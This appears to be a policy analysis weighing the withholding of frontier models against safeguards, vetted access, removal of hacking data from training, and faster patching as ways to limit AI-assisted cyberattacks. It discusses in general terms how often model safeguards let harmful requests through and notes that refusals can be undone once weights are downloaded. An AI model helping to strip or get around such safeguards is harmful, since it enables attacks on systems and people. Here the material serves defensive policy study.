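The main alternative to withholding the newest model is to sell it with safeguards and put safeguards on older models that are nearly as capable. OpenAI now does this with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic with Fable 5.2. Which approach reduces risk more depends on the capability gap between generations and on how many attackers get past the safeguards.

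The baseline is the best open-weight model, since no rule can withdraw it. In this hypothetical example, the older closed model would add 10 attacks a month to that baseline, and the newest would add 12 if the generation gap is small or 40 if it is large. The table shows how many extra attacks remain under each rule.

| Rule | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 12 | 40 |
| Withhold the newest, leave the older one unrestricted | 10 | 10 |
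| Safeguards on both that stop 60% of the harm | 4.8 | 16 |
| Safeguards on both that stop 90% of the harm | 1.2 | 4 |

Safeguards on the newest model work better than withholding it if the share of harm they let through is smaller than the older model's extra attacks divided by the newest model's. With the small gap, that limit is 10/12, or 83%, so even poor safeguards work better than withholding. With the large gap, it is 10/40, or 25%, so only good safeguards work better.

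For comparison, GPT-6 Astra's safeguards let through 8.5% of harmful requests in OpenAI's tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol's let through 41%. If those rates carried over to real harm, safeguards like Astra's would be better than withholding whether the gap is small or large, and safeguards like Sol's would be better only if it is small. The rates probably don't carry over fully, because a determined attacker can keep trying and a company's own tests may miss the method that works.

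By this reasoning, Anthropic had a fair case for withholding Mythos Preview in April, because the gap in exploit development was large and the company believed no developer had adequate safeguards. The case for withholding only Mythos 5.1 would have been weak, because it was barely better than Mythos 5 on ExploitGym.

Vetted access can be combined with either approach. It is most valuable when the capability gap between models is large, because excluded defenders then lose the most. When the gap is small, they can do nearly the same work with an older model, and a long application process may take more effort than the access is worth.

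Removing hacking material from training data is the main proposal that still limits a model after people download it. AISI notes that refusals are often easy to undo once someone has the weights. Moonshot's removal of this material reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's odds of success on the company's own test by a factor of 2.2. If doubling the odds corresponds to doubling the length of task a model can handle, and that length doubles every 4.7 months, the removal offset about five months of progress. This conversion between different tests is rough, but five more months would usefully extend a lag of four to seven months.

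Data removal helps only if no other open model is already as good. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher than the reduced Kimi model, so attackers could download that instead. Data removal therefore helps most when closed models are far ahead of all open ones and every leading open-weight developer does it.

Faster patching helps whatever the gap between model generations, because it protects against attackers using old models, new models or no model at all. When the gap is small, it is clearly better than restricting the newest generation. When the gap is large, it makes a restriction more useful, because defenders can fix more flaws before similar capabilities become widely available. Epoch AI expects that if Mythos-class capabilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch "much faster" to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

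Some old systems can't be patched, whatever AI companies do, and the NCSC wants their owners to replace them or take them off the internet. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* attributes much of the backlog to organisations putting short-term gains ahead of resilient products for years. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now expects open models to reach capabilities comparable to the Astras' during 2027. An organisation that needs a year to replace its old systems may not finish before then, even if it starts now.
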